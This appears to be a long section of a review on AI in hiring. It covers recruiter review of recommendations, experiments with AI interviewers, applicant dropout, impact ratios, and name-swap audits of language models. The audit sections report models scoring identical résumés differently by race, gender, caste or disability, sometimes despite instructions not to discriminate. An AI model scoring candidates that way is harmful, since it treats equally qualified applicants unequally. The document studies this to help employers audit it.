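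For each method, the researchers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men. For vacancies where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the system's top recommendations. It was 0.79 among the candidates recruiters chose from the list, and adding those they found by searching raised it to 0.85. When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio was 0.81.

The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is good evidence that review changed the outcome, because both figures describe choices for the same vacancies. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is weaker evidence, since recruiters decided when to use the list and may have used it for different kinds of jobs. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters chose better workers.

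These recruiters had more candidates to choose from than Wilson and colleagues' participants. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and could add people whom the system had missed. Recruiters might make less effort if the recommendations were better. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, a pattern known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

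Zhao and Wei warn that a model's score can anchor reviewers, leading them to look for reasons to confirm it. An employer could reduce this risk by having recruiters rate candidates before seeing the score. To find out whether review helps, Zhao and Wei suggest comparing recruiters working alone, recruiters who see only the model's prediction, and recruiters who also see the evidence behind it. The comparison should measure the quality of decisions and whether recruiters defer to the model more for some groups than for others. In Marta's case, a recruiter who saw only the total of 4.0 would have little reason to question it, but one who also saw the evidence would notice that the model gave her a 4 for planning rotas without citing a line from her résumé.

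## Do interviews conducted by language models lead to better hires?

Marta's résumé doesn't mention planning staff rotas, so somebody has to ask her whether she has done it. Few employers can afford to interview every applicant, but using a language model to interview them costs much less.

An interviewer collects information by asking questions and following up on the answers, and also judges what the answers reveal about the candidate. People usually do both at once. An employer using a language model can separate these tasks, for example by having the model ask the questions and a recruiter read the transcript and decide. Evidence that a model asks good questions doesn't show that it can judge the answers.

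### An experiment with 67,000 applications

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 were eligible. A computer randomly assigned 13,557 of the eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to one with an AI voice agent built on a language model. The rest could choose either kind of interview.

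The recruiters and the AI used the same guide, which listed up to 14 topics such as work experience and willingness to work changing shifts. Both could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative change |
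|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Applicants who started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Applicants still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |
| Starts per 100 offers | 64.7 | 68.0 | +5% |
| Starters still employed after a month | 82.0% | 81.9% | 0% |

The 17% gain in retention means that an applicant was 17% more likely to get an offer, start the job and still be there a month later. More offers will raise that figure even if recruiters choose no better than before. Most of the increase here comes from the extra offers. Offers rose 12%, starts per offer rose 5%, and the share of starters who stayed a month barely changed (1.119 × 1.050 × 0.998 = 1.173).

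In the AI group, 55.6% of offers led to someone still employed after a month, compared with 53.1% in the human group, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabarian and Henkel report a slightly clearer gap among people who accepted an offer, with 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group still employed after a month.

The extra hires don't seem to have been worse, though. If recruiters had simply lowered their standards, average retention should have fallen, and it didn't. The revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), also reports no decline in new hires' productivity. The AI interviews may have revealed suitable applicants whom recruiters would otherwise have missed. But if recruiters' ratings barely predict who stays, hiring people with slightly lower ratings would also leave retention unchanged.

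To isolate better selection, the firm would have to make offers to the same share of each group. Recruiters could rank the applicants, the firm could make offers to the top 9% of each group, and the researchers could then compare how the two sets of hires perform. PSG had little reason to do this, because it recruits continuously and wants everyone above a certain standard, so it benefits from having 12% more acceptable applicants. A company with a single vacancy for a customer service manager would benefit only if the person it hired was better.

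*Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) reports an experiment whose design Jabarian and Henkel registered in advance. PSG had no role in the analysis. After the experiment, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm.

### What else differed between the groups

The AI could interview an applicant immediately, whereas a recruiter needed an appointment. Speed helps an employer because good applicants may take another job while they wait. The economists Benzell and Fradkin point out in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast episode about the experiment, that this difference in speed makes it harder to tell whether the AI's questions were responsible for the results.

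The recruiter's role also differed. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they hadn't conducted, so they may have been less influenced by a first impression or an enjoyable conversation. To measure this effect, the experiment would have needed an additional group in which one recruiter asked the questions and another judged the transcript.

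Recruiters rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own (2.01 compared with 1.90 on a three-point scale) but gave those ratings less weight. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, an interview rating one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when the recruiter had conducted the interview and 7 points when the AI had. Recruiters appeared to give the language test slightly more weight in the AI group. Since interview impressions can distract people from better evidence, this shift may itself have improved some decisions.

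### Were the AI's interviews more consistent?

The transcripts suggest that the AI's interviews were more structured than the recruiters'. The AI covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters 5.5. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, a summary of a January 2026 version of the paper, reports a topic-order correlation of 0.53 for the AI and 0.33 for recruiters. The AI therefore followed a more consistent order, although it still adapted its questions to each applicant.

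Recruiters covered less partly because they ended about 25% of their interviews early when the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The AI did so in about 7%. Stopping early saves time when the requirement is essential, but recruiters then miss what the applicant would have said in the rest of the interview.

The AI group received more offers even though about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures.

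Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's interviews gave recruiters more useful information. They show that applicants interviewed by people were more likely to get an offer if their interviews covered more topics and had more exchanges. But a recruiter who likes an applicant will keep talking, so the good impression may have led to the longer interview rather than the reverse. Offers are also recruiters' decisions, so these correlations don't show which interviews best predict job performance.

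### Giving recruiters an AI interview report

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interview helps recruiters choose among applicants they would otherwise know only from their résumés. The study used an AI interviewer made by micro1, where two of the four authors worked. The interviewer asks an opening question about each skill the job requires, adapts its follow-ups, and sets a short coding task for technical jobs. A language model then rates each skill on a four-point scale. Unlike in the Philippine experiment, the AI both collected the information and made a first judgment of it.

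In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw each candidate's résumé and an automated résumé score, while recruiters for the other also saw the AI's report. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and a hiring manager interviewed the 108 who turned up, without knowing which group each came from. If no-shows count as failures, about 46% of those chosen with the report passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it, a gain of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5.

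In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 25,536 applicants for a junior software job to an application process with an AI interview and 8,957 to one without. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. The gain, counted in the same way, was 20 points, with a standard error of 11.8.

These estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points in the first experiment and from −3 to 43 in the second. In the second, 19 of 35 finalists passed in the AI group and 12 of 35 in the other, a difference of seven people. Recruiters for the AI group also had more applicants to choose from, which could explain up to 4.5 points of the gain, according to one of Aka and colleagues' simulations. In the first experiment, each recruiter saw only one group's candidates, so differences between recruiters could also have affected the result.

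#### What passing the next interview shows

Passing a human interview is a weaker measure of a good hire than doing the job well. The AI and the hiring manager both judged how candidates talked about technical work, so they may have favored some of the same irrelevant qualities. Zhao and Wei warn that candidates can score well in a fluent AI conversation because of a communication style unrelated to job performance, and a human interviewer may like that style too.

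A higher pass rate also doesn't necessarily mean better hires, because the employer rejects the finalists who fail. A manager has to invite about 3.5 finalists to find one who passes when the pass rate is 29%, and about 2.2 when it is 46%. If the manager's standard stays the same, the main benefit may be fewer interviews with finalists who fail. Aka and colleagues have no data on the hires' performance or retention.

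The second experiment gives better evidence that the AI can check claims on a résumé, which a person can't do just by reading it. About 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required programming skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent software developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts without seeing the AI's ratings. For 96% of the skills, the developer and the AI agreed on whether the candidate had shown any proficiency.

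#### Larger gains for junior candidates

Aka and colleagues also used micro1's past records to predict who would pass a human interview. Adding the AI's ratings to the résumé score and other basic information raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for everyone else. The gain was about 0.10 larger for junior candidates, with a standard error of 0.045.

This makes sense, because people early in their careers have less to put on a résumé. But all the candidates in these records had already passed a recruiter's screen, and some hiring managers may have heard about the AI's report before deciding. Aka and colleagues regard the results of their two experiments as the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve, because both involved junior technical jobs.

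### Who drops out

Aka and colleagues invited applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, and only about one in four completed it. In the second experiment, recruiters in practice ignored the people who didn't finish, so the process selected for willingness to do the interview as well as for skill.

Education, experience, gender and résumé score explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Motivation may matter more. Among applicants whose LinkedIn profiles the researchers checked five months later, 21% of those who failed the AI interview had a new job, compared with 16% of those who never completed it. Willingness to spend 40 minutes on an application could be useful for an employer to know about, but it could also reflect how much free time a person has.

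Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants in the second experiment spent 4,170 hours on AI interviews and that recruiters saved about 78 hours, or one hour for every 53 that applicants spent.

Some of these applicants would have dropped out of any hiring process. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) measured this in an experiment run from Monash University with 3,296 applicants for programming, web design and content jobs in the United States. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Another had to attend a live interview on Zoom. The largest group had to record answers to five set questions, with no interviewer present. The table shows the percentage of each group that completed its step.

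| Applicants | Click a link | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85 | 68 | 40 |
| Postgraduate degree | 88 | 77 | 41 |
| Most experienced 10% | 89 | 78 | 36 |
| Top 10% by résumé score | 92 | 71 | 44 |

Clicking a link takes far less effort than an interview, so the live interview is the fairer comparison, although only 94 people were in that group. Many more applicants dropped out of the recorded interview, even though they could do it whenever they liked. Aka and colleagues say this effect was concentrated among the most qualified, but the table shows only that well-qualified applicants dropped out at roughly the same rate as everyone else. That is still a problem for an employer that hoped to lose mainly weak applicants. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

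AI doesn't seem to have been the main reason applicants failed to finish. Avery and colleagues told some applicants that AI would evaluate their recordings and others that people would. The completion rate was only 3 percentage points lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered the completion rate by 6 points.

In a separate experiment, 606 people with relevant skills imagined being invited to one of these interviews. They rated recorded interviews as less fair than live ones, and thought the employer would invite more applicants to them (35% compared with 21%), which would reduce each person's chances. Zhao and Wei cite a theory that applicants judge fairness partly by whether they are treated with respect and can show what they can do, and recorded interviews, in which nobody replies, may seem to offer little of either.

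#### Why applicants in the Philippines reacted differently

When applicants in the Philippines could choose between the AI interviewer and a recruiter, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This may be largely because the AI was available immediately. Applicants rated the AI interview as less natural, but they were about as willing to recommend the firm as those interviewed by a recruiter. These ratings come from a survey that only 14% of recipients completed, so they may not represent all applicants.

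An applicant's choice of interviewer can affect their chances. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, so an employer could mark applicants down for choosing it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which this practice helps the firm and high-ability applicants but leaves low-ability applicants worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

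### When a model judges the answers

Avery and colleagues also compared how four professional recruiters and a commercial AI model scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews using the same criteria. The developers had trained the model on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts, so it belongs with the trained models rather than with general models that an employer prompts.

The researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants whom the model scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' score. These are correlations of only about 0.14 and 0.08. With both scores in the same analysis, the model's lead was 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the evidence that it predicted new jobs better is suggestive but not conclusive. The model had a clearer lead in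 predicting the seniority of applicants' jobs, but the researchers hadn't registered that outcome in advance.

The recruiters seem to have formed an impression early. Their ratings of the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their ratings of each later answer, while the model's ratings correlated at 0.49 to 0.56. The recruiters' ratings of later answers also barely improved the prediction of new jobs. An employer could reduce this problem without AI by giving each answer to a different rater.

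Getting a new job is a questionable criterion for this comparison because it shows that another employer wanted the applicant, but not how well the applicant worked. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform that supplied the model. If some of the later employers screened applicants with the same model, its scores would predict who got hired even if they didn't predict who performed well.

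Aka and colleagues' data are less encouraging about AI scores. Among the applicants they checked on LinkedIn, 23% of those who passed the AI interview had a new job after five months, barely more than the 21% of those who failed. The two studies used different AI systems, jobs and follow-up periods, so neither result refutes the other.

### How much of the benefit comes from standard questions?

Selection research suggests that much of a structured interview's value comes from asking every candidate the same job-related questions. The Philippine experiment partly fits this view, since the AI followed the interview guide more closely than the human recruiters did and its interviews led to more hires of acceptable quality. But the recruiters had the same guide, so the experiment compared a fairly structured interview with a slightly more structured one. It found no clear improvement in the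 quality of the average hire.

Standard questions are also only part of a structured interview. PSG's recruiters still weighed the interview against the test scores by judgment, and a formula might have improved their decisions more than the AI interviewer did. Aka and colleagues' experiments compared the AI's report with no interview information, so the gain may come from having any interview rather than from its structure. A better test would have both people and AI conduct interviews with and without fixed questions, and have the same recruiters judge all the transcripts.

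The evidence is thinnest for skilled jobs. PSG's interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes and dealt partly with practical matters such as commuting and shifts. Someone interviewing a senior engineer or a hospital manager has to assess the candidate's judgment in unfamiliar situations, and for that a good follow-up question may matter more than covering every topic. After reading the 2025 paper, Fradkin raised his estimate of the probability that AI interviews are better than human ones from 20% to 75% for call-centre jobs, but only from 1% to 5% for jobs in general.

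None of these studies tests whether a prompted model's interview scores predict job performance. PSG could test this with records it already has. A model could score the stored interview transcripts of people the firm hired, and researchers could compare both those scores and the recruiters' ratings with how productive the workers were.

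## Do language models reduce or add to group differences in who gets selected?

A score that predicts performance well can still have an adverse impact, meaning that one group is selected far less often than another. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The four-fifths rule flags ratios below 0.80.

A language model could lower this ratio in two ways. It might score candidates lower because of their group, for example by giving a résumé a lower score when the name at the top is Lakisha instead of Emily. Or it might reward things that are more common in one group, such as a career without gaps. Most research on language models has tested only the first.

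### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in selection

Suppose that 20% of White applicants pass a screen, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The pass mark is then 0.84 standard deviations above the White average. On ability tests, the average Black score is 0.79 standard deviations below the White average, so the pass mark is 1.63 standard deviations above the Black average and 5.1% of Black applicants pass. The impact ratio, which is the Black pass rate divided by the White pass rate, is 5.1 ÷ 20, or 0.26. For structured interviews, the gap is 0.23 standard deviations, so 14.2% of Black applicants pass and the ratio is 0.71.

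The table repeats this calculation for other pass rates, using the gaps that Sackett and colleagues list for five methods.

| Method and Black–White gap | 5% of White applicants pass | 20% pass | 50% pass | 80% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity tests (0.10) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Structured interviews (0.23) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Biodata (0.33) | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
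| Years of job experience (0.49) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Ability tests (0.79) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The same interview passes the four-fifths rule when 50% of White applicants get through but fails it when 20% do. At that lower rate, any score gap above about 0.15 standard deviations violates the rule. An impact ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rate, and a vendor can make a product look better by reporting the ratio at a lenient cut-off.

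A low ratio can also arise by chance. If 10 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women pass, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be luck.

### The trade-off between validity and diversity

For decades, employers who wanted both good predictions and a diverse workforce faced a trade-off, because the ability test, which researchers considered the best predictor, also had the largest gap between Black and White applicants. Employers could reduce adverse impact by giving the test less than the weight that best predicted performance, or by setting a very low pass mark, but either option gave up some of the expected gain in performance.

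The lower validity estimates for ability tests make the choice easier. Suppose an employer already uses a structured interview and considers adding an ability test with equal weight. Assume the two sets of scores correlate at 0.20. The validity of the combined score is then the sum of the two validities divided by √(2 + 2 × 0.20) ≈ 1.55. The group gap in the combined score is likewise the sum of the two gaps divided by 1.55.

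With the 1998 estimates, adding the ability test raises validity from 0.51 to 0.66. With the 2022 estimates, it raises validity only from 0.42 to 0.47, and with the later validity estimate of 0.23 for ability tests, it adds nothing. In every case, the group gap grows from 0.23 to 0.66 standard deviations. If 20% of White applicants pass, this lowers the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.33.

Berry, Lievens and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, did this kind of analysis for six methods: biodata, ability tests, conscientiousness tests, structured interviews, integrity tests and situational judgment tests, which ask applicants how they would handle a described problem. They conclude that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces adverse impact. However, an employer still has to give up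 some validity to reach a ratio of 0.80.

"Little or no effect" is an average. Dropping the ability test from the full set of six methods lowers validity by 0.05. Sackett and colleagues get a result close to zero because they compare combinations with the same number of methods, so another method replaces the test. Their conclusion also depends on the disputed new estimates, which several of the same researchers produced. If the true validity of ability tests is 0.35, adding one to the interview in the example raises validity by 0.08 instead of 0.05. For jobs with long, expensive training, ability tests may still be worth the loss of diversity, since they predict learning best.

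### Does the same score mean the same thing in each group?

A low impact ratio doesn't show that a screen is biased in the sense psychologists usually mean, which is that people with the same score go on to perform differently depending on their group. Psychologists call this differential prediction, or predictive bias.

Sackett, Zhang and Berry (2023), in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection*, take up an earlier argument that this bias depends on three quantities: the gap between groups in scores, the gap in performance, and the validity of the test. With gaps in standard deviations and the same validity in both groups:

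predicted gap in performance = validity × gap in scores

A test underestimates the lower-scoring group's performance if the actual performance gap is smaller than the predicted one, and overestimates it if the actual gap is larger. An ability test with a score gap of 0.79 predicts a performance gap of 0.40 if its validity is 0.51, the older estimate, but only 0.24 if its validity is 0.31, the newer one. If the actual gap were 0.30 (an invented figure), the test would underestimate Black applicants' performance under the older estimate and overestimate it under the newer one. The dispute over range restriction therefore also affects judgments about bias.

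A test can be free of predictive bias and still have a severe adverse impact. If the actual performance gap were exactly the predicted 0.24, an employer who could select on performance itself would have an impact ratio of about 0.70, compared with 0.26 when selecting on the test. The test is unbiased for people with any given score, but it exaggerates the group difference in performance because it predicts performance weakly. A more valid screen would exaggerate it less.

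The same arithmetic applies to a language model that gives lower scores for awkward English. Suppose its scores have a validity of 0.20 and second-language speakers score 0.40 standard deviations lower than native speakers. Even if the scores had no predictive bias, the expected gap in job performance would be only 0.08 standard deviations. But if 20% of native speakers passed, the impact ratio would be 0.54.

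Checking for differential prediction requires performance data for each group. For language models prompted to screen résumés, nobody appears to have published even the overall correlation between the models' scores and job performance. If performance is measured by supervisors' ratings, prejudice among supervisors would also distort the check.

### How employers respond to names

The human baseline for name-swap audits comes from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for a signal such as the name, and count the callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Roughly 9.7% of applications with distinctively White names got callbacks, compared with 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67 with no difference in qualifications.

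*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the experiment with 83,000 applications that Bommasani and colleagues later compared with algorithmic screening. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

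Some newer papers give a smaller figure for this experiment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a within-employer gap of 1.6 points. The choice of figure affects whether an old language model looks worse than employers or about the same.

### Name-swap audits of language models

Audits of language models copy this method at much lower cost. In the best-known early audit, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used three models that turn text into numbers to rank résumés by how closely they matched a job description. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. Roy and colleagues cite other audits from that year that found racial and gender disparities when GPT models ranked résumés.

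The findings have never been uniform, though. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues detected no racial or gender bias in a few models. Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that study also differed in education and experience, which could hide an effect of race. In a large 2025 experiment, An and colleagues found higher scores for female-associated names and lower scores for Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. Castleman and colleagues, as already described, found that some models favoured Black and female candidates.

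#### Fourteen models, one method

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison across model generations. They took about 6,000 advertisements for entry-level US jobs, matched to the companies in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. Fourteen models from eight developers answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race, and 13 of the models also judged 48,048 pairs each for gender.

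The table shows five of the models. Positive numbers are percentage points in favour of White or male names, and negative numbers are in favour of Black or female names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White and male names. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear racial gap. Two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The largest racial gap was 3.01 points, for Llama 3.1 8B. Ten of the 12 newer models tested on gender favoured women, and the largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

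Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations. They suggest that the later training developers use to teach models how to behave first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they did not test any model before and after such training, and their only model from before the reversal is GPT-3.5. Its gap was about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers, and was larger only in comparison with the 1.6-point figure.

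A gap in percentage points can also mislead, because its relative size depends on the pass rate. A gap of 2.12 points gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if half of the favoured group passes, and 0.79 if a tenth does.

#### Small averages and large individual changes

Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving the net gap of 3 points. For Gemma 4 31B, the answers differed in only 2% of pairs. Some of the differences may be responses to particular names, and some may be ordinary variation between runs.

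Roy and colleagues found the same pattern with Indian surnames. They compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. They tested four models on 80 named versions of each résumé. On average, the type of surname had no statistically significant association with scores or shortlisting. But one DeepSeek model scored a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor, which has a protected-group surname, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. In another case, the applicant with the protected-group surname scored higher, with 78 against 55.

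The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, and among thousands of comparisons some large differences will arise by chance. The examples are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste prejudice, though either one harms an applicant who gets 30 instead of 70.

A candidate's name can also change how much weight a model gives to their qualifications. In the study of Gemini 2.0 Flash at the freelance marketplace Malt, Hoffmann and colleagues used first names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The names had a minimal effect on average scores, but the same qualifications counted for different amounts depending on the group. For example, a model could penalise inexperienced women more than inexperienced men and reward experienced women more than experienced men, and a comparison of average scores would show no difference.

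*Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks for such effects in the summaries that models write for recruiters. It uses résumés that differ only in the applicant's full name, drawn from 320 first names across eight combinations of race and gender. It links unstable hiring decisions to evaluative wording that changes with the name. A recruiter who reads only the summary could not tell that the name had affected the wording.

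### How the design of an audit changes its result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a preregistered test of models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The difference between asking for ratings and asking for rankings was about as large as the demographic effects they were looking for.

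Forced choices are especially risky. Nemotron-3-Ultra, one of the models in Roy and colleagues' study, strongly favoured whichever résumé came second. If auditors always put the Black-named résumé second, they would find a large preference for Black applicants, and if they always put it first, they would find a large preference against them. Auditors can fix this by showing every pair in both orders. Forced choices also measure the size of a preference badly, though they show its direction well. This problem is harder to fix, and it also affected the comparisons of human and machine-written summaries.

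The paper on pain management also reports a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses. The size or direction of the estimated bias could change with the cue. A null result for one cue, such as a first name, is therefore weak evidence about others, such as a surname, a dialect or membership of a professional association.

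Language models can show group differences with realistic prompts that don't appear with simpler ones. Gao and colleagues gave models only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, with a tidy candidate profile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company descriptions from public careers pages and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed neutral then showed gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

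An employer therefore has to audit its own prompt, using its own job descriptions and pass rate. The recent audits suggest that names affect most newer models' decisions less than they affected employers' decisions in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, and often in the opposite direction. Favouring Black or female names is still unequal treatment of people with the same qualifications.

### Adverse impact without names

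Suppose a model ignores names but rejects everyone with a career gap of more than a year, and passes 40% of the rest. If 10% of male and 30% of female applicants have such a gap, 36% of the men pass and 28% of the women. The impact ratio is 28/36, or 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. A name-swap audit would find no bias, because changing Maria to Mark on a résumé would not change the model's decision. If a woman's name instead raised her chance of passing by one percentage point, the audit would find a preference for women, but women would still pass less often than men.

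The audit changes only the name, but in a real applicant pool, schools, job titles, hobbies and writing style also differ between groups. The review in the pain-management paper cites evidence that models make racist decisions from dialect alone, and that nine open-weight models could infer applicants' identities from the prose of résumés stripped of identifying details.

A model that scores written answers may also reproduce some of the group gap found on ability tests, even if the employer doesn't use one, to the extent that it measures the same abilities. In the automated written interviews described earlier, the scores for critical thinking were related mainly to verbal reasoning.

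#### What real applicant pools show

Few impact ratios from real applicants are public. The main figures for general language models come from the vendor Eightfold, which found race ratios of 0.64 to 0.81 even after removing names. The gender ratios were between 0.85 and nearly 1.

The race results are less clear than they look. Each ratio divides the lowest pass rate among the seven groups by the highest, so random variation in small groups tends to lower it. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.77 compares Native American with Asian applicants. Black and White applicants passed at nearly the same rate, 65.9% and 68.5%. Anzenberg and colleagues also combined results from many jobs. If one group applied more often for jobs in which few people scored well, its overall pass rate would be lower even if the model treated everyone alike within each job.

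The cut-off was each model's median score, so at least half of the applicants passed. An employer that set a higher cut-off could get lower ratios from the same scores. If the groups differed in relevant qualifications, some of the gap would remain even with a perfectly accurate model.

None of this shows whether the models added to group differences or reduced them. That would require comparing the models' selections with those recruiters would have made from the same pool. The study of the Danish job portal Jobindex comes closest to that comparison, but the system it studied was not a language model, and its figures for recruiters working alone came from different vacancies.

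### Age and disability

Researchers have tested age and disability much less than race and gender, partly because they are harder to isolate. An auditor can change only the name on a résumé, but a 60-year-old's résumé normally contains decades more work than a 30-year-old's. To vary age, the auditor has to leave out most of a career, add an unexplained gap, or let the qualifications differ. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so they did not test its effect.

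Models may also show biases that combine age and gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men in the résumés it wrote, and rated older men's résumés more highly. People aren't neutral about age either; the HR and banking professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment favoured younger applicants. Removing birth and graduation dates does little to hide an applicant's age if the résumé still lists a first job in 1988.

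*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-4 would prefer an ordinary CV to a version with extra achievements connected to disability, such as a leadership award and a scholarship. This is a stronger design than a simple swap because the second CV was at least as good as the first. GPT-4 ranked the second CV first in only about a quarter of 60 comparisons. After the researchers gave it written instructions about disability and inclusion, it did so in 37 of 60, but with little or no improvement for some conditions, including depression. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how current models behave, but it is a reason to test them.

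Impact ratios are also less useful for disability. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and a ratio for disabled applicants as a whole could hide a serious problem for a few of them. If an AI interviewer's speech recognition fails for someone who stammers, that person needs a different way to take the interview, even if the overall ratio is good.

### What remedies do to validity and impact

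Removing names is easy and shouldn't reduce validity, because a name doesn't affect how well someone works. It prevents the most direct form of unequal treatment but, as Eightfold's results suggest, doesn't remove differences that come from the rest of the résumé. If a model slightly favours Black or female names, removing names could slightly lower those groups' selection rates.

Anzenberg and colleagues instructed the general models, in capital letters, not to judge candidates on protected attributes such as race, gender and disability, but the models still produced the low ratios. This isn't surprising, since the instruction didn't specify which qualifications deserve less weight.

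#### Changing what counts

Changing the weights on the predictors affects more of the problem, and sometimes raises validity while reducing adverse impact. Years of experience have a validity of only 0.07 and a Black–White gap of about 0.49 standard deviations. An empirically keyed biodata questionnaire has a validity of 0.38 and a gap of 0.33. If an employer weights the two equally and they are uncorrelated, the combined score has a validity of 0.32 and, when 20% of White applicants pass, an impact ratio of 0.39. Dropping experience raises validity to 0.38 and the ratio to 0.60.

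These figures are rough because they come from different samples. But Gemini's largest penalty in the Malt study was for too little experience, so language models may well give heavy weight to experience, which predicts job performance poorly and differs between groups. An employer that has the model rate each qualification separately, then combines the ratings with a formula, can remove that weight.

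Other changes improve the ratio but lower validity, such as giving less weight to a dimension that predicts performance well and has a large gap. The employer can calculate both effects for several sets of weights and choose among them openly, instead of leaving the weights to the model.

Lowering the pass mark for everyone also raises the ratio. This suits a weak, early screen such as a résumé score, if the employer can afford to assess more people at the next stage. If the next stage has a larger gap between groups, the final ratio may be no better. Lowering the pass mark for only one racial group would also raise the ratio, but US federal law forbids it.

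#### Changing the model

Developers can build the trade-off into a model's training, as HireVue's did by penalizing group gaps. To see how much validity the penalty sacrificed, a buyer needs the validity and impact ratios of the same model with and without it. A high impact ratio alone is easy to achieve, since choosing candidates by lottery would give an expected ratio of 1 and a validity of zero.

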